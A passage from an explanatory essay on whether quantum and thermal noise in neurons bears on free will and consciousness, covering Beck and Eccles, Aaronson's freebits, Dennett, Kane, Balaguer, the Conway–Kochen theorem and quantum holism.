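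A different pattern of impulses need not mean a different decision. London and colleagues concluded that this part of the cortex is so noisy that it probably relies on how often neurons fire rather than on the exact timing of each impulse. Average firing rates can stay almost the same while individual impulses change. If someone at the café strongly prefers cake, they will probably choose it whichever neurons fire first. But if they are almost undecided, two groups of neurons may be so evenly matched that a few impulses determine the choice.

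Arthur Houweling and Michael Brecht showed in 2008 that a single neuron can sometimes affect behaviour. They trained rats to respond when they felt electrical stimulation of the cortex, then stimulated just one neuron. The rats responded slightly more often than without stimulation. But the neuron fired a burst of impulses, and the rats had learned to watch for this kind of signal, so the experiment does not show that one impulse, let alone one ion channel, can change an ordinary choice.

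### Thermal noise and quantum chance

Physiologists can explain nearly all of this noise as the effect of heat. Warming an ion channel by 10 °C makes it open about three times as fast, as we would expect if jostling molecules push its gate over an energy barrier. At the synapse, calcium ions diffuse and bind to proteins at random. The network amplifies the noise it receives but adds no new physical source of randomness. No one has measured a contribution to the noise from a special quantum effect.

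However, the jostling itself may have a quantum origin. Albrecht and Phillips (2012), in *Origin of probabilities and their application to the multiverse*, treat molecules as billiard balls. Quantum mechanics leaves each ball's position and momentum slightly uncertain, and every collision increases the uncertainty. With real billiard balls a metre apart, the initial uncertainty is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ metres, and each collision makes it about 70 times larger. After eight collisions it is as large as a ball, so quantum mechanics no longer determines which ball will be hit next. By the same calculation, the uncertainty in water at body temperature reaches the size of a molecule in less than one collision. Albrecht and Phillips infer that all the randomness in water is fundamentally quantum.

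On this view, it makes no sense to ask what percentage of the noise is thermal and what percentage is quantum, because "thermal" describes how strongly the molecules move and "quantum" describes why their movements are unpredictable even in principle. In *Neural Unpredictability, the Interpretation of Quantum Theory, and the Mind-Body Problem*, Donald also traces the unpredictability of neurons to small uncertainties in molecular motion, but he rejects the idea that the brain is a quantum computer. This unpredictability would be a quantum effect only in the trivial sense, and in the de Broglie–Bohm theory it would not be real chance.

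Albrecht and Phillips extend the argument to a tossed coin. Random movements of ion channels make the timing of nerve signals uncertain by about a millisecond. They calculate that this could change the coin's rotation by half a turn and so reverse the result. But their figures imply a coin that turns more than 600 times a second. A coin tossed by hand turns about 40 times a second, so the same timing error would change its rotation by only about a thirtieth of a turn. Quantum noise in the nerves would therefore change the result of only the closest tosses. Their argument about water is stronger because it does not depend on the details of the hand or the coin.

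### Tunnelling at the synapse

The physicist Friedrich Beck and the neurophysiologist John Eccles proposed in 1992 that a more specific quantum event decides whether a synapse releases transmitter. Eccles was a dualist and wanted to explain how a non-physical mind could move the body. Their model makes four assumptions:

1. An impulse releases at most one vesicle from a given nerve terminal, and usually none.
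2. Before release, a "quasi-particle" (a movement of several atoms that behaves like a single particle) has to cross an energy barrier.
3. It crosses by tunnelling, so quantum chance decides whether the vesicle opens.
4. An act of will briefly raises the probability of release at many synapses.

The third assumption requires a light particle, because heat would otherwise dominate. *Understanding Physical Processes in Describing a State of Consciousness* (2023) puts the upper limit at about six times the mass of a hydrogen atom. This figure follows if a particle of mass M is confined to a width ℓ of 0.1 nanometres and its quantum energy, h²/(2Mℓ²), where h is Planck's constant, must exceed the thermal energy kT/2. The limit is rough, since the textbook formula for a particle in a box gives a quarter as much quantum energy, which would lower the limit to about one and a half hydrogen masses.

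The fourth assumption would give the will considerable power. In the earlier example, if each release probability rose from 0.25 to 0.30, a neuron that needs 25 releases to fire would go from a 54 per cent chance of firing to nearly 90 per cent. Closer to Truth's *Beck Eccles's Quantum Processes in the Synapse* quotes Beck and Eccles's description of intention as "momentarily increasing the probability of exocytosis", the release of a vesicle's contents.

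Beck and Eccles did not identify the quasi-particle. Georgiev and James Glazebrook later suggested a Davydov soliton, a travelling vibration that distorts the protein around it. According to *Quantum information theoretic approach to the mind-brain problem* (2020), the soliton's mass is about 5 per cent of a proton's, so it could tunnel easily. They proposed that it acts on the SNARE proteins, which zip together and pull the vesicle against the cell membrane. This makes the model more specific, but nobody has observed a soliton triggering release in a synapse.

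Ordinary chemistry already explains well why release is uncertain. Release depends steeply on calcium. At the junction between nerve and muscle, halving the calcium outside the cell can reduce release to about a sixteenth. Small random differences in how much calcium enters, and where, can therefore decide whether a vesicle opens. Tunnelling might still contribute to one of the steps, and the review *Quantum biology* suggests that it may affect both ion channels and transmitter release. That would support the third assumption at most, since a particle can tunnel without a mind acting on it.

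Orch OR places the quantum influence before the neuron fires. Hameroff (2012), in *How quantum brain biology can rescue conscious free will*, locates it in the cell body and dendrites (the branches that receive signals). This raises the same question of how any such influence could respect the laws of probability.

### Why a mind could not tilt the odds

If quantum physics gives a neurotransmitter release a probability of 0.25 and a mind raises it to 0.30, the Born rule is false for that event, even though each individual result is unpredictable. Erwin Schrödinger and Searle objected to quantum accounts of free will on similar grounds.

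Experimenters could in principle detect even a slight change in quantum probabilities caused by a mind. Suppose the Born rule gives a result a 50 per cent chance and a mind raises it to 51 per cent. In 62,500 trials, the expected number of occurrences would rise from 31,250 to 31,875. The standard error is about 125, so the difference would be five standard errors. At ten trials a second, the experiment would take less than two hours.

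Synapses are harder to test because their release probabilities change with recent activity and the supply of calcium, so an extra percentage point could easily have an ordinary cause. To exclude such causes, researchers would have to know the physical state well enough to calculate what the probability should have been. They would also fail to detect a mind that intervened only once in a lifetime, although that intervention would still break the rule.

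A mind that influenced quantum events without changing their statistics would leave no such trace. Masi (2024), in *Quantum Indeterminacy and Libertarian Panpsychism*, thinks such influence is possible because the laws fix how often each result occurs but not the order. Five heads and five tails, for example, can come in 252 orders. Masi uses a simulation of photons passing through two slits to show that someone who chose the order of the results could steer a randomly moving particle to a target without changing the overall distribution.

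But the Born rule also covers sequences. For ten separately prepared systems, each with two equally likely outcomes, it makes all 1,024 possible sequences equally likely. Suppose a mind produces "heads" whenever someone wants to raise an arm and "tails" whenever they don't. The totals may look normal, but anyone who recorded the person's wishes would find that the results matched them every time, which had a 1 in 1,024 chance of happening. After twenty trials, the chance would be about one in a million. The mind would leave no trace only if the results matched the person's wishes no more often than chance predicts, and then it is hard to see what influence the mind has.

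In *Quantum Indeterminism, Free Will, and Self-Causation*, Masi (2023) makes the related point that an encrypted message looks like random noise to anyone without the key. This is a good reason not to infer a lack of purpose from a lack of pattern. If intentions controlled the results, however, a record of those intentions would serve as the key.

### States that nobody can copy

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson looks for unpredictability that does not break the Born rule. Aaronson (2013), in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, starts from the no-cloning theorem, which states that no machine can copy an unknown quantum state. Suppose a machine correctly copied |0> as |0>|0> and |1> as |1>|1>. Because the Schrödinger equation is linear, the machine would turn the electron state 0.6|0> + 0.8|1> into

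0.6|0>|0> + 0.8|1>|1>.

Two independent copies would instead be

0.36|0>|0> + 0.48|0>|1> + 0.48|1>|0> + 0.64|1>|1>.

A machine built to copy an unknown quantum state can produce an entangled pair instead of a copy. Measuring the original does not help, because one measurement cannot reveal both amplitudes and generally changes the state. If someone's choices depend on such states, nobody could scan that person's brain well enough to duplicate it exactly or predict what the person will do. In an interview with the Brain Preservation Foundation, Aaronson gives the example of a sodium channel whose exact quantum state might later influence whether a neuron fires.

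Aaronson also wants more than ordinary quantum randomness. A physicist who knows the state of a radioactive atom can say exactly how likely it is to decay in the next hour. Aaronson is interested in what economists call Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, where people cannot assign definite probabilities. He proposes that some quantum states, which he calls "freebits", have this kind of uncertainty because they date back to the beginning of the universe and have left no large-scale record from which someone could work them out. This uncertainty would not violate the Born rule, which gives probabilities only once the state is known.

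A critic in *Quotes and Notes on Scott Aaronson's The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* objects that all uncertainty, Knightian or not, belongs to the person who is uncertain and not to the world. Aaronson answers that the usual arguments for always assigning a probability assume that a rational person must be willing to take one side of any bet, and that people may reasonably refuse. This supports the claim that Knightian uncertainty can be rational, but it does not show that any physical system has it, which depends on whether freebits exist.

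Aaronson describes several discoveries that would refute the proposal:

- a machine that scans people without harming them and then predicts their choices, or the exact probabilities of those choices
- evidence that a copyable description of the brain, such as its connections and their strengths, is enough to predict behaviour, so that finer quantum details make no difference
- evidence that every quantum state that affects the brain has left an earlier large-scale record from which it could be worked out.

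So the proposal is testable, although the tests are far beyond present technology. Aaronson discusses the objection that the weather might also amplify freebits. He accepts that this kind of unpredictability is not sufficient for free will.

### What pseudo-random numbers could do

Experimenters have studied separate links in the chain from molecules to behaviour, but nobody has traced the opening of one channel all the way to a different choice. Researchers also don't know how often people's choices are close enough for a few impulses to decide them, or how long the amplification takes. No one can do the obvious experiment, which is to return a brain to exactly the same state many times and see whether the choice changes.

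Noise can be useful whatever its source. *Why are probabilistic laws governing quantum mechanics and neurobiology?* speculates that a purely deterministic brain would probably not work. Yet computers get many of the same benefits from pseudo-random numbers, which a fixed rule produces from a starting number. One such rule multiplies a number by 5, adds 3 and keeps the remainder after dividing by 16. Starting from 7, it gives 6, 1, 8, 11, 10, 5, 12. This sequence soon repeats, but better rules produce sequences that no practical test can distinguish from chance.

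A hare that turns at random is harder for a fox to catch, and a pseudo-random rule would work just as well if the fox could not discover it. Such a rule could also break a tie between cake and ice cream, or make an animal occasionally try a new food. Aaronson makes a similar point about a robot with a quantum random-number generator. If someone secretly replaced the generator with a good pseudo-random program, nobody watching the robot would notice. The difference would matter only to an observer who knew the program and its starting number, and could therefore predict the robot's next action.

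## Whether chance gives an agent more freedom

A quantum random-number generator would not obviously make a robot freer, and philosophers have long argued about a similar problem for people. If the past and the laws of nature fix what someone will do, the choice seems not to be up to them, because nobody controls the past or the laws. If the past leaves the choice open, someone with exactly the same thoughts and wishes might have chosen differently, so the choice seems to be luck. *Van Inwagen's Libertarianism* (2012) quotes the American philosopher Peter van Inwagen's summary of this worry: an act that occurs by chance cannot be under the agent's control, and so cannot be free.

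Compatibilists hold that a choice can be free even if the past determined it. Libertarians (in the non-political sense) believe that people have free will and that it requires some undetermined choices, so they have to explain how such a choice can be more than luck.

### Dennett's compatibilism

Dennett thought free will is worth wanting because of abilities such as foreseeing trouble, avoiding it and correcting one's own mistakes. All of these can exist in a deterministic world. Suppose a cyclist sees a car door opening ahead and swerves. Light from the door reaches her eyes, her brain predicts a crash, and her arms turn the handlebars. If determinism is true, the past had fixed that she would swerve. She still avoided the door, and a cyclist looking at his phone would have hit it.

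In an interview with Reason magazine, Dennett blamed much of the fear of determinism on a confusion with fatalism, the idea that something will happen whatever anyone does. Under determinism, what happens depends on what people do, and what they do depends on what they know.

Critics answer that a cyclist whose actions are determined could not have done otherwise. In an article with Christopher Taylor, Dennett replied that "could have" refers to a range of similar situations, not to an exact repetition of one. A golfer who misses a short putt could have holed it if she usually holes such putts when the wind or her grip is slightly different. Information Philosopher's *Who's Afraid of Indeterminism?* quotes their comparison of a deterministic world to a computer playing chess. The computer plays the same series of games whenever it is restarted with the same program. One program can still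 be better than another at spotting threats, and adding real chance would not improve it. Taylor and Dennett conclude that indeterminism adds no worthwhile opportunities or abilities.

The American philosopher Robert Kane agrees that these abilities matter but thinks people want something more. In *Free Will and the Dialectic of Selfhood* (Kane, 2009), he points to novels such as *Brave New World*, in which people can do whatever they want because others have conditioned them to want only what they can have. He also describes a young man on trial for a fatal robbery. As the court hears how his parents neglected and abused him, people start to wonder whether he had any part in becoming the person he is. Kane's term for having such a part is "ultimate responsibility".

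Compatibilists can say that the people in *Brave New World* are unfree because someone else controls them, whereas an ordinary upbringing has no controller with plans of its own. This distinction explains why manipulation is worse than ordinary influence, but it does not give the young man ultimate responsibility, which compatibilists have to say nobody needs. In 1978 Dennett wrote in *On Giving Libertarians What They Say They Want* that compatibilism was the "strategic favorite", but that nobody had yet devised a version free of problems.

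### The two-stage model

The same essay offered libertarians a place for chance in decisions. The model works as follows:

1. When someone faces an important decision, a partly undetermined process brings considerations to mind.
2. The person dismisses some of them as irrelevant, consciously or unconsciously.
3. The person weighs the rest and decides.

Suppose that a hospital in another city offers a nurse a job. She thinks of the higher pay, which counts 4 points in favour, and the higher rent, which counts 2 against. She also thinks of the colour of the uniforms, but dismisses it. The total is +2, so she accepts. By chance, she might also have thought of her father, who is getting frail. This would have counted 5 points against, bringing the total to −3, and she would have declined. Nobody could have predicted her decision with certainty, because chance affects which considerations occur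 to her. But in either case she thinks equally well about those that do, and decides for reasons that she accepts as her own.

Dennett liked this model for several reasons. It makes decisions depend mainly on intelligent selection and weighing, and it lets moral education make a difference without settling everything in advance. It also gives a role to smaller decisions along the way, as when the nurse decides she has thought enough, knowing that further thought might change her mind, and accepts responsibility for stopping there.

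Dennett then asked whether the chance had to be real. Perhaps the nurse fails to think of her father because of what she had for breakfast. Breakfast has nothing to do with the merits of the job, so whether she thinks of him is as random to her as if it depended on an undetermined event in an atom. In both cases, she would weigh the remaining considerations in the same way and choose for the same reasons. He concluded that a deterministic process would work just as well, as long as it had no systematic connection with the decision.

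In Information Philosopher's *Free Will*, Bob Doyle argues that Dennett put chance in the right place but was wrong to treat pseudo-random numbers as good enough. Doyle thinks quantum chance breaks the chain of causes running from the beginning of the universe to each decision, and allows ideas that were not already implicit in the past. He also points out that an eavesdropper can crack a code based on pseudo-random numbers by working out the algorithm, and that quantum noise was available to living things billions of years before anyone wrote an algorithm.

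The point about evolution is weaker than it looks, because pseudo-randomness does not need a programmer. Shuffling a pack of cards may be completely deterministic and still put them in an order unrelated to what the players want. Dennett argued in *Elbow Room* (1984) that natural selection similarly needs a source of variation that is unpatterned, but it need not be uncaused. Doyle is right that only real chance leaves the future open, but an open future does not help the nurse weigh her reasons better.

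Many libertarians object instead that chance comes too early in this model. Once the considerations have come to the nurse's mind, only one decision is possible, and she did not control which ones came. Dennett anticipated this objection and admitted that he might have made indeterminism harmless only by putting it in "an irrelevant place".

### Kane's self-forming actions

Kane puts chance in the choice itself, though only in some choices. His reasoning starts from ultimate responsibility:

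1. People are ultimately responsible for an action only if they are at least partly responsible for whatever was sufficient to produce it, including their character.
2. They can be responsible for their character only through earlier choices that shaped it.
3. If character and circumstances also determined each of those earlier choices, the same question arises about them, and so on without end.
4. So some choices in a person's life must be undetermined.

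Kane calls these choices self-forming actions. Most free actions are not self-forming. An honest woman may be unable to keep a wallet she finds, but she still returns it of her own free will if earlier self-forming actions helped make her honest.

Kane's main example is a businesswoman who is on her way to an important meeting when she sees someone being attacked in an alley. She feels morally obliged to stop and get help, but her ambition makes her want to go on. Kane suggests that a different network of neurons is active for each motive, and that she makes a choice when the network for it reaches a certain threshold. Each network creates noise that hinders the other. He supposes that this conflict makes her brain sensitive to chance events in individual neurons, so the outcome is undetermined until one network reaches its threshold.

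She is therefore making two efforts at once. Whichever succeeds, she has done something she was trying to do, for reasons she had, and she accepts it as her choice. Kane compares her to someone who solves a mathematical problem despite distracting noise. The noise might have prevented the person from solving it, but they still deserve credit for the solution.

Kane (2009), in *Libertarianism*, gives two further examples. In the first, a man swings his arm at a glass table to break it, and chance events in his nerves leave it open whether he will hit it hard enough. If the table breaks, chance would be a poor excuse to give his wife. In the second, three assassins have a 50, 80 and 100 per cent chance of hitting their targets, and all three succeed. It would be absurd to sentence them to 50, 80 and 100 years in prison. Kane infers that chance can reduce people's control over whether they succeed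 without reducing their responsibility when they do.

These examples show that an undetermined result can be someone's own doing. But we blame each assassin largely because he had already made up his mind, and the businesswoman has not made up hers. She makes the same two efforts whether she helps or walks away, so the efforts cannot explain why she deserves praise in one case and blame in the other. Kane replies that the noise is part of the effort, so chance does not take over after the effort ends. He also accepts that her past reasons do not fully explain her choice. He compares her to a novelist who has not settled a heroine's character and develops it by deciding what the heroine does next.

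Trying to do two incompatible things may seem odd. Kane answers that people are not aware of making both efforts, just as they are not aware of the brain's separate processes for handling different features of a scene. This is possible, but nobody has found the two competing networks he describes.

It is also unclear which choices count as self-forming. According to Information Philosopher, Kane came to rely on general quantum and thermal noise, which is always present in the brain. *Self-Forming Actions, Non-Self-Forming Actions, and Indeterminism* argues that all choices are therefore undetermined on Kane's own scientific picture, and that this undercuts his distinction between self-forming actions and other choices. Kane could reply that noise makes a real difference only when the two sides of a choice are evenly matched. But the honest woman would still have a tiny chance of keeping the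 wallet, so self-forming actions would differ from other choices only in degree.

Dennett's question about pseudo-random numbers applies here too. If the noise in the two networks were pseudo-random, the businesswoman would struggle just as hard and accept her choice just as fully. Kane's account of her control would still fit, and she would lose only ultimate responsibility. Real chance matters to Kane because it stops the regress in his argument, not because it gives anyone more control. He himself says that indeterminism reduces control over each thing a person is trying to do.

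### Balaguer's torn decisions

Mark Balaguer makes the bolder claim that the right kind of indeterminism guarantees the right kind of control. In *Why there are no good arguments for any interesting version of determinism*, Balaguer (2009) starts with what he calls torn decisions, in which someone has reasons for two or more options, has no view about which is best, and chooses without resolving the conflict. Choosing between cola and root beer can be a torn decision, as can deciding whether to accept an exciting job in an unattractive city. Unlike Kane's self-forming actions, torn decisions certainly exist, because Balaguer defines them by how they feel, but this leaves open whether any of them are undetermined.

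Suppose that someone's reasons favour cola and root beer equally. If the chance of each at the moment of choice is also about 0.5, and nothing else significantly affects which drink the person picks, Balaguer calls the decision wholly undetermined. If an unconscious liking for the cola advertisement raises its chance to 0.8, the decision is partly determined. The reasons may still determine *that* the person will buy one of the two drinks. His argument for control runs roughly as follows:

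1. A torn decision is a conscious event in the person's brain.
2. If it is wholly undetermined, nothing outside the person's conscious reasons and thought influences which option they choose.
3. The person chooses consciously, on purpose and for reasons.
4. So the person, and nothing else, settles which option it is.

This argument explains why a libertarian might welcome indeterminism. Unconscious compulsions can deprive someone of control over a choice, and a wholly undetermined decision is free of them. But the argument's last step is doubtful, because if nothing else settles the choice, it may be that nothing settles it at all, rather than that the person does. Derk Pereboom, a philosopher who doubts that people have the free will needed for blame, raises this objection against theories like Kane's and Balaguer's. Everything about the person before the choice leaves both options open,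 so the person seems to have no further part in deciding between them.

Balaguer's condition is also hard for a real brain to meet. If an ion channel happens to open just before the choice and tips the balance towards cola, something outside the person's conscious thought has influenced the result. Noise that reaches the decision from elsewhere in the brain would therefore count against this kind of freedom. The chance has to be part of the decision itself, which Balaguer thinks is probably spread out over time. He thinks it is an open empirical question whether any torn decisions meet the condition. This seems right, and no experiment described so far comes close to answering that question.

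### The replayed decision

Van Inwagen's best-known argument about luck, from a paper of 2000, concerns a woman, Alice, who must choose between lying and telling the truth. She tells the truth, and her choice is undetermined. God then returns the universe to its exact state just before the choice and lets it run again, a thousand times. Suppose that Alice tells the truth 493 times and lies 508 times, counting the original choice. As the proportions of truths and lies stabilize, anyone watching would become convinced that the next replay is a matter of chance. But the original choice was no different from the replays, so it seems to have been a matter of chance as well. *Van Inwagen's Libertarianism* presents the argument as an attack on the idea that undetermined acts can be under an agent's control.

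In *The replay argument against agential control*, Pruss (2022) asks what else might happen over a very large number of replays. If Alice told the truth every time, a compatibilist would be satisfied that her honesty explained it, but a libertarian would suspect that her choice was determined. If the proportion of truthful replays never settled, her behaviour would look even less like a reasoned choice. No pattern would convince everyone that Alice was in control, which suggests that counting the results is a poor test of control.

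Kane accepts that one can call the outcome "a matter of chance", but he denies that this removes responsibility. We could also replay the man's blow to the table 1,001 times. The table might break in 493 of the replays, and in each of those the man would still have broken it. Kane thinks responsibility depends on control over the whole process. In his view, people wrongly suppose that an agent must be able to steer the individual neurons on which a result depends, which nobody does even when lifting a cup.

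This is a good answer to the claim that chance always excludes responsibility, but van Inwagen's question is why Alice lies in one replay and not in another. Kane can say that she had reasons for either choice, but he cannot point to anything about her that differs between the replays before she chooses. In *Why Free Will Remains a Mystery*, Shabo strengthens the objection by comparing undetermined choices with openly randomised results. Suppose that a quantum device in Alice's head picks one of her two motives and makes her act on it. Nobody would call this an exercise of free will, so libertarians have to explain how her ordinary choice differs. Kane's best reply is that the noise comes from her own conflicting efforts rather than a device. That makes the process more clearly hers, but it gives her no more control over the outcome.

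Van Inwagen himself believes in free will and thinks it incompatible with determinism. He concludes that it is a mystery.

### The coincidence objection

Other libertarians say that the agent, as a whole person or a non-physical self, directly causes the choice. This view, called agent causation, answers the question of what settles the matter. Pereboom objects that it makes the success of physics a wild coincidence:

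1. Suppose that physics gives a certain kind of choice a probability of 0.6.
2. In 1,000 such cases, about 600 people should make that choice, and the number should nearly always fall between 570 and 630.
3. If the agents are free to choose independently of these probabilities, nothing makes their choices add up to such a number.
4. So if the totals always matched the physical probabilities, it would be an incredible coincidence.

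A defender could say that the totals do not match, but then free choices would break the Born rule or some other law, and there is no sign that they do. Alternatively, agents might match the probabilities because their reasons incline them to choose one way 60 per cent of the time. That removes the coincidence but makes the agent's extra causal power hard to distinguish from ordinary chance. The objection does not affect Kane or Balaguer, because they take the choice itself to be a physical process, which would be expected to follow physical probabilities.

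The neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell tries to avoid both determinism and a non-physical self. In *Free Agents* (2023), he argues that evolution produced living things that act for their own reasons. Physics allows this, in his view, because the present state of a brain does not fix its next state, and the organism as a whole settles what happens.

In *Does Quantum Mechanics allow for Free Will?*, Goff criticises a paper in which Mitchell defends the same idea. Goff imagines deciding whether to water a plant called Susan. He supposes that physics gives a 90 per cent chance that he will water it, and that someone makes a million exact duplicates of him at that moment. About 900,000 of them will water the plant, give or take a few hundred, and repeating the experiment will give a similar number each time. Goff argues that if the decision were entirely up to each duplicate, we would have no reason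 to expect such a stable number. He concludes that physical probabilities constrain a choice as much as deterministic laws do.

"As much" goes too far, since a 90 per cent chance leaves each duplicate able to do either thing. But Goff is right that the probabilities are already fixed, leaving no room for the organism to influence them. Mitchell's best reply is that the organism's deciding *is* the physical process, and that the 90 per cent reflects how much the organism cares about the plant. But an organism could also decide in this way in a deterministic world, as Dennett thought. Goff prefers to say that the laws of physics hold only when no other causes are at work, so an agent could change the probabilities without breaking a law. On that view, experiments on brains should find departures from the Born rule, as in the case of a mind that tilts the odds.

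Recent work has not resolved the dispute. In 2025 Anton argued that an undetermined action is not random if the agent performs it for a reason. This fits the businesswoman, who has reasons either way, but they do not explain why she does one thing rather than the other. Van Inwagen (2025), in *Ginet's Principle*, complains that philosophers have blurred the meaning of "free will". He says it used to mean that people deciding between two courses of action are sometimes able to take either, and some now add that the agent must be the source of the action. Chance could help with having two options without making anyone the source of the one they take. Ohmura and Kuniyoshi argued in 2026 that causal closure does not imply determinism. Their argument leaves more than one future possible, but does not explain how an agent chooses between them.

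### The Conway–Kochen theorem

In *The Free Will Theorem*, the mathematicians Conway and Kochen (2006) proved that if experimenters have a little free will, so do elementary particles. "Free" here means only that earlier events do not determine the experimenter's choice or the particle's response.

The theorem concerns particles with a spin of 1. Measuring the square of such a particle's spin along any direction gives either 0 or 1. Conway and Kochen (2008), in *The Strong Free Will Theorem*, make three assumptions:

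- **SPIN.** Measurements along three perpendicular directions always give two 1s and one 0.
- **TWIN.** Physicists can prepare two particles that always give the same answer when measured along the same direction, however far apart they are.
- **MIN.** If the measurements are so far apart that no light signal could connect them in time, each experimenter can freely choose a direction, and that choice does not affect the other particle's response.

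Quantum mechanics predicts SPIN and TWIN, while the part of MIN about distant effects comes from relativity. People take at least a tenth of a second to make a choice, and light travels nearly 20,000 miles in that time, so Conway and Kochen imagine one experimenter on Earth and the other on Mars. The proof is roughly this:

1. Suppose that the past determines how each particle would respond to every possible choice.
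2. By MIN, the response on Mars depends only on the direction chosen there. So there is a fixed list of answers for that particle, one for each direction.
3. By TWIN, the particle on Earth must give the answers on the same list.
4. By SPIN, the list must contain two 1s and one 0 for any three perpendicular directions.
5. No such list exists. Kochen and Ernst Specker had proved this in 1967, and a set of just 33 directions is enough to show it.
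6. So the past does not determine the responses.

The theorem assumes that the experimenters' choices are free, so it does not show that people have free will. Conway and Kochen acknowledge that they cannot prove this assumption. *The Free Will Function* (2012) points out that it would be circular to assume free will to refute determinism and then use the result to make room for free will.

Determinists can avoid the theorem's conclusion in other ways. *Constraints on determinism* (2014) restates the theorem as a contradiction among determinism, free choice of measurements, the independence of each result from the distant choice, and the predictions of quantum mechanics. The de Broglie–Bohm theory keeps determinism by giving up that independence. Conway and Kochen reply that no such theory can fit relativity. Goldstein, Tausk and colleagues answer in *What Does the Free Will Theorem Actually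 Prove?* (2009) that the conflict between determinism and this kind of independence was not new, since it follows from John Bell's 1964 theorem.

Bell's assumption of free choice does not require libertarian free will. According to *The super-indeterminism in orthodox quantum mechanics does not implicate the reality* (2016), Bell needed only choices that were "effectively free for the purposes at hand". A pseudo-random program could choose the measurement directions, as long as the particles' responses had no connection with the program.

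In *On the Free Will Theorem*, Kochen (2022) tries to remove the assumption altogether. A computer goes through 40 sets of three perpendicular directions in a fixed order and stops at the first set for which the supposed list of answers breaks the SPIN rule. It then measures the particle along those directions, and the result contradicts the list without anyone having made a free choice. But the argument still supposes that the list would stay the same whichever set the computer measured. A determinist can deny this by saying a shared past fixes both the computer's settings and the particle's properties. Most physicists find such a conspiracy hard to believe, but the theorem does not rule it out.

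If particles are free in Conway and Kochen's sense, so is a radioactive atom that decays at an undetermined moment, yet nobody holds the atom responsible for when it decays. Conway and Kochen insist that their particles are not merely random, because "free behavior can be twinned, while random behavior cannot". Goldstein and colleagues give a counterexample in which the particle on Earth produces each of the three permitted sets of outcomes with probability 1/3, and the particle on Mars produces the matching outcome whenever the measurement directions coincide. Each particle's own probabilities are the same whatever the distant experimenter chooses, so the outcomes are both random and twinned.

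Kochen accepts that tossing a coin does not make a decision free. He speculates that if the brain is a quantum network, correlations between particles could be the precursor of human free will. But if the noise in the businesswoman's two networks always matched the noise in someone else's brain, she would still have no more control over whether she stopped to help.

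## Whether a quantum process would explain experience

Even if quantum physics gives people no extra control over their choices, it might explain why they have experiences. Suppose experiments confirm everything Orch OR needs: superpositions in living microtubules last 10⁻⁷ seconds, gravity collapses them, and anaesthetics prevent this at exactly the doses that make people unconscious. Scientists would know much more about the brain, but would they know why coffee tastes of anything?

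### The same gap

Chalmers argued in 1995 that quantum processes would not explain experience. A complete theory of those processes in microtubules would describe amplitudes, how they change and what their collapse causes. This is more structure and dynamics, so on Chalmers's view we could still ask why the processes give rise to experience, just as we can with firing neurons. The physicist Sean Carroll, although a physicalist, agrees in *Consciousness and the Laws of Physics* (2021) that Penrose and Hameroff's theory answers questions about first-person experience no differently from any other physical account.

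Chalmers also suggested that people are tempted to connect consciousness with quantum mechanics because both are mysterious and so might have a common source. He jokingly calls this the "Law of Minimization of Mystery" in a passage that DeBrota and List quote. Two mysteries do sometimes have one solution. In the nineteenth century, James Clerk Maxwell concluded that light was an electromagnetic wave because the speed he calculated for such waves from electrical measurements matched the measured speed of light. But nobody has used a quantum state to calculate anything about how an experience feels.

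Patricia Churchland remarked that pixie dust in the synapses would explain about as much as quantum coherence in microtubules. The comparison is unfair on testability, since Orch OR makes predictions. Her better point is that naming an unusual ingredient does not explain how it produces perception, memory or attention.

Dennett also rejected quantum theories of the mind. Szanto, in *Dan Dennett and my Quantum Proposition*, recalls that Dennett called them all "skyhooks", after a pilot who was told to keep circling and replied that his plane had no skyhook to hang from. Chalmers thinks a quantum process would explain only more of what the brain does and leave experience unexplained, whereas Dennett thinks that once we have explained what the brain does, nothing is left for a quantum process to explain. In a 2020 podcast with Carroll, *Daniel Dennett on Minds, Patterns, and the Scientific Image*,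 Dennett compared consciousness to a voice. It is hard to say what kind of thing a voice is, but nobody thinks a "voice-throat problem" remains after biologists and acoustic engineers have finished their work.

Evidence that entangled nuclei affect which contents become famous in the brain would weaken Dennett's objection but not Chalmers's. Dennett could simply add the nuclei to his account.

### Entanglement and the combination problem

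Quantum physics may be more useful to people who already believe that matter has properties that physics does not describe. Panprotopsychism is the view that the basic constituents of matter have properties that are not experiences but can jointly make up experience. Orch OR is a panprotopsychist theory because it places such properties in the geometry of space-time. Wiest, who defends Orch OR, points out that physicists have often added basic properties, such as electric charge and spin, to their theories.

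Panprotopsychists then have to explain how small proto-experiential parts could combine into one unified experience, which is known as the combination problem. William James imagined twelve men who each think of one word of a twelve-word sentence. Nobody thinks the whole sentence, however close together the men stand.

An entangled state might help because it belongs to the whole system. Two electrons can be in either of these states:

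(|0>|0> + |1>|1>)/√2 or (|0>|0> − |1>|1>)/√2.

In both states, each electron measured alone gives 0 half the time, and no measurement on just one electron can reveal which state the pair is in. But if an experimenter applies the mixing operation that reveals interference to both electrons before measuring them, the results always agree for the first state and always differ for the second. The plus or minus sign is a fact about the pair. Two coins in closed boxes can also be arranged to match or differ, but each coin already has a face showing, and the two faces determine whether they match.

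Wiest builds an argument on this feature of entanglement:

1. At any moment, a person's experience is a single whole with several parts, such as the redness and roundness of an apple.
2. This whole affects what the person does.
3. In a classical system each part responds only to its immediate neighbours, so a complete description never has to mention a larger whole. A tornado is just air molecules pushing one another.
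4. So no classical system contains a whole with effects of its own.
5. An entangled state is a whole that cannot be reduced to its parts in this way, and experiments on distant particles confirm its effects.
6. So the physical basis of experience is probably an entangled state.

Chalmers, who calls the general idea "quantum holism", thinks it has more attractions than some other solutions to the combination problem. In a related proposal from 2019, the physicist Christoph Simon suggested that experience is connected with a complex entangled state of spins in the brain, which the exchange of photons continually renews.

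Step 4 is the most doubtful. Tegmark had replied to this kind of argument with the example of a guitar string. Each bit of the string moves only because its neighbours pull on it, but a physicist can describe the same motion as a few waves that each involve the whole string. Wiest answers that the motion can always be described in terms of neighbours, so the waves are wholes only for someone who chooses to see them that way.

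Dennett would say that a pattern can be real even if a complete description could leave it out. He imagines a Martian who tracks every particle and predicts that two people will arrive at a house in half an hour, one with a bottle of wine. The woman in the house makes the same prediction because her husband has just phoned to say he is bringing his boss to dinner. She has picked up a real pattern, since she could make money by betting on it. By this standard, tornadoes and thoughts are real and have effects, although they consist of smaller things. Wiest needs a stricter standard, on which a whole has effects only if those effects cannot be traced to its parts, and it is far from obvious that experience meets it.

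The unity in step 1 may not require physical unity either. The sentence "the red apple is round" describes one apple with separate letters. Similarly, a brain might represent redness and roundness as belonging to one thing while processing them in different places. Panprotopsychists will reply that this explains how the brain represents an apple as one thing, but not how one subject experiences it.

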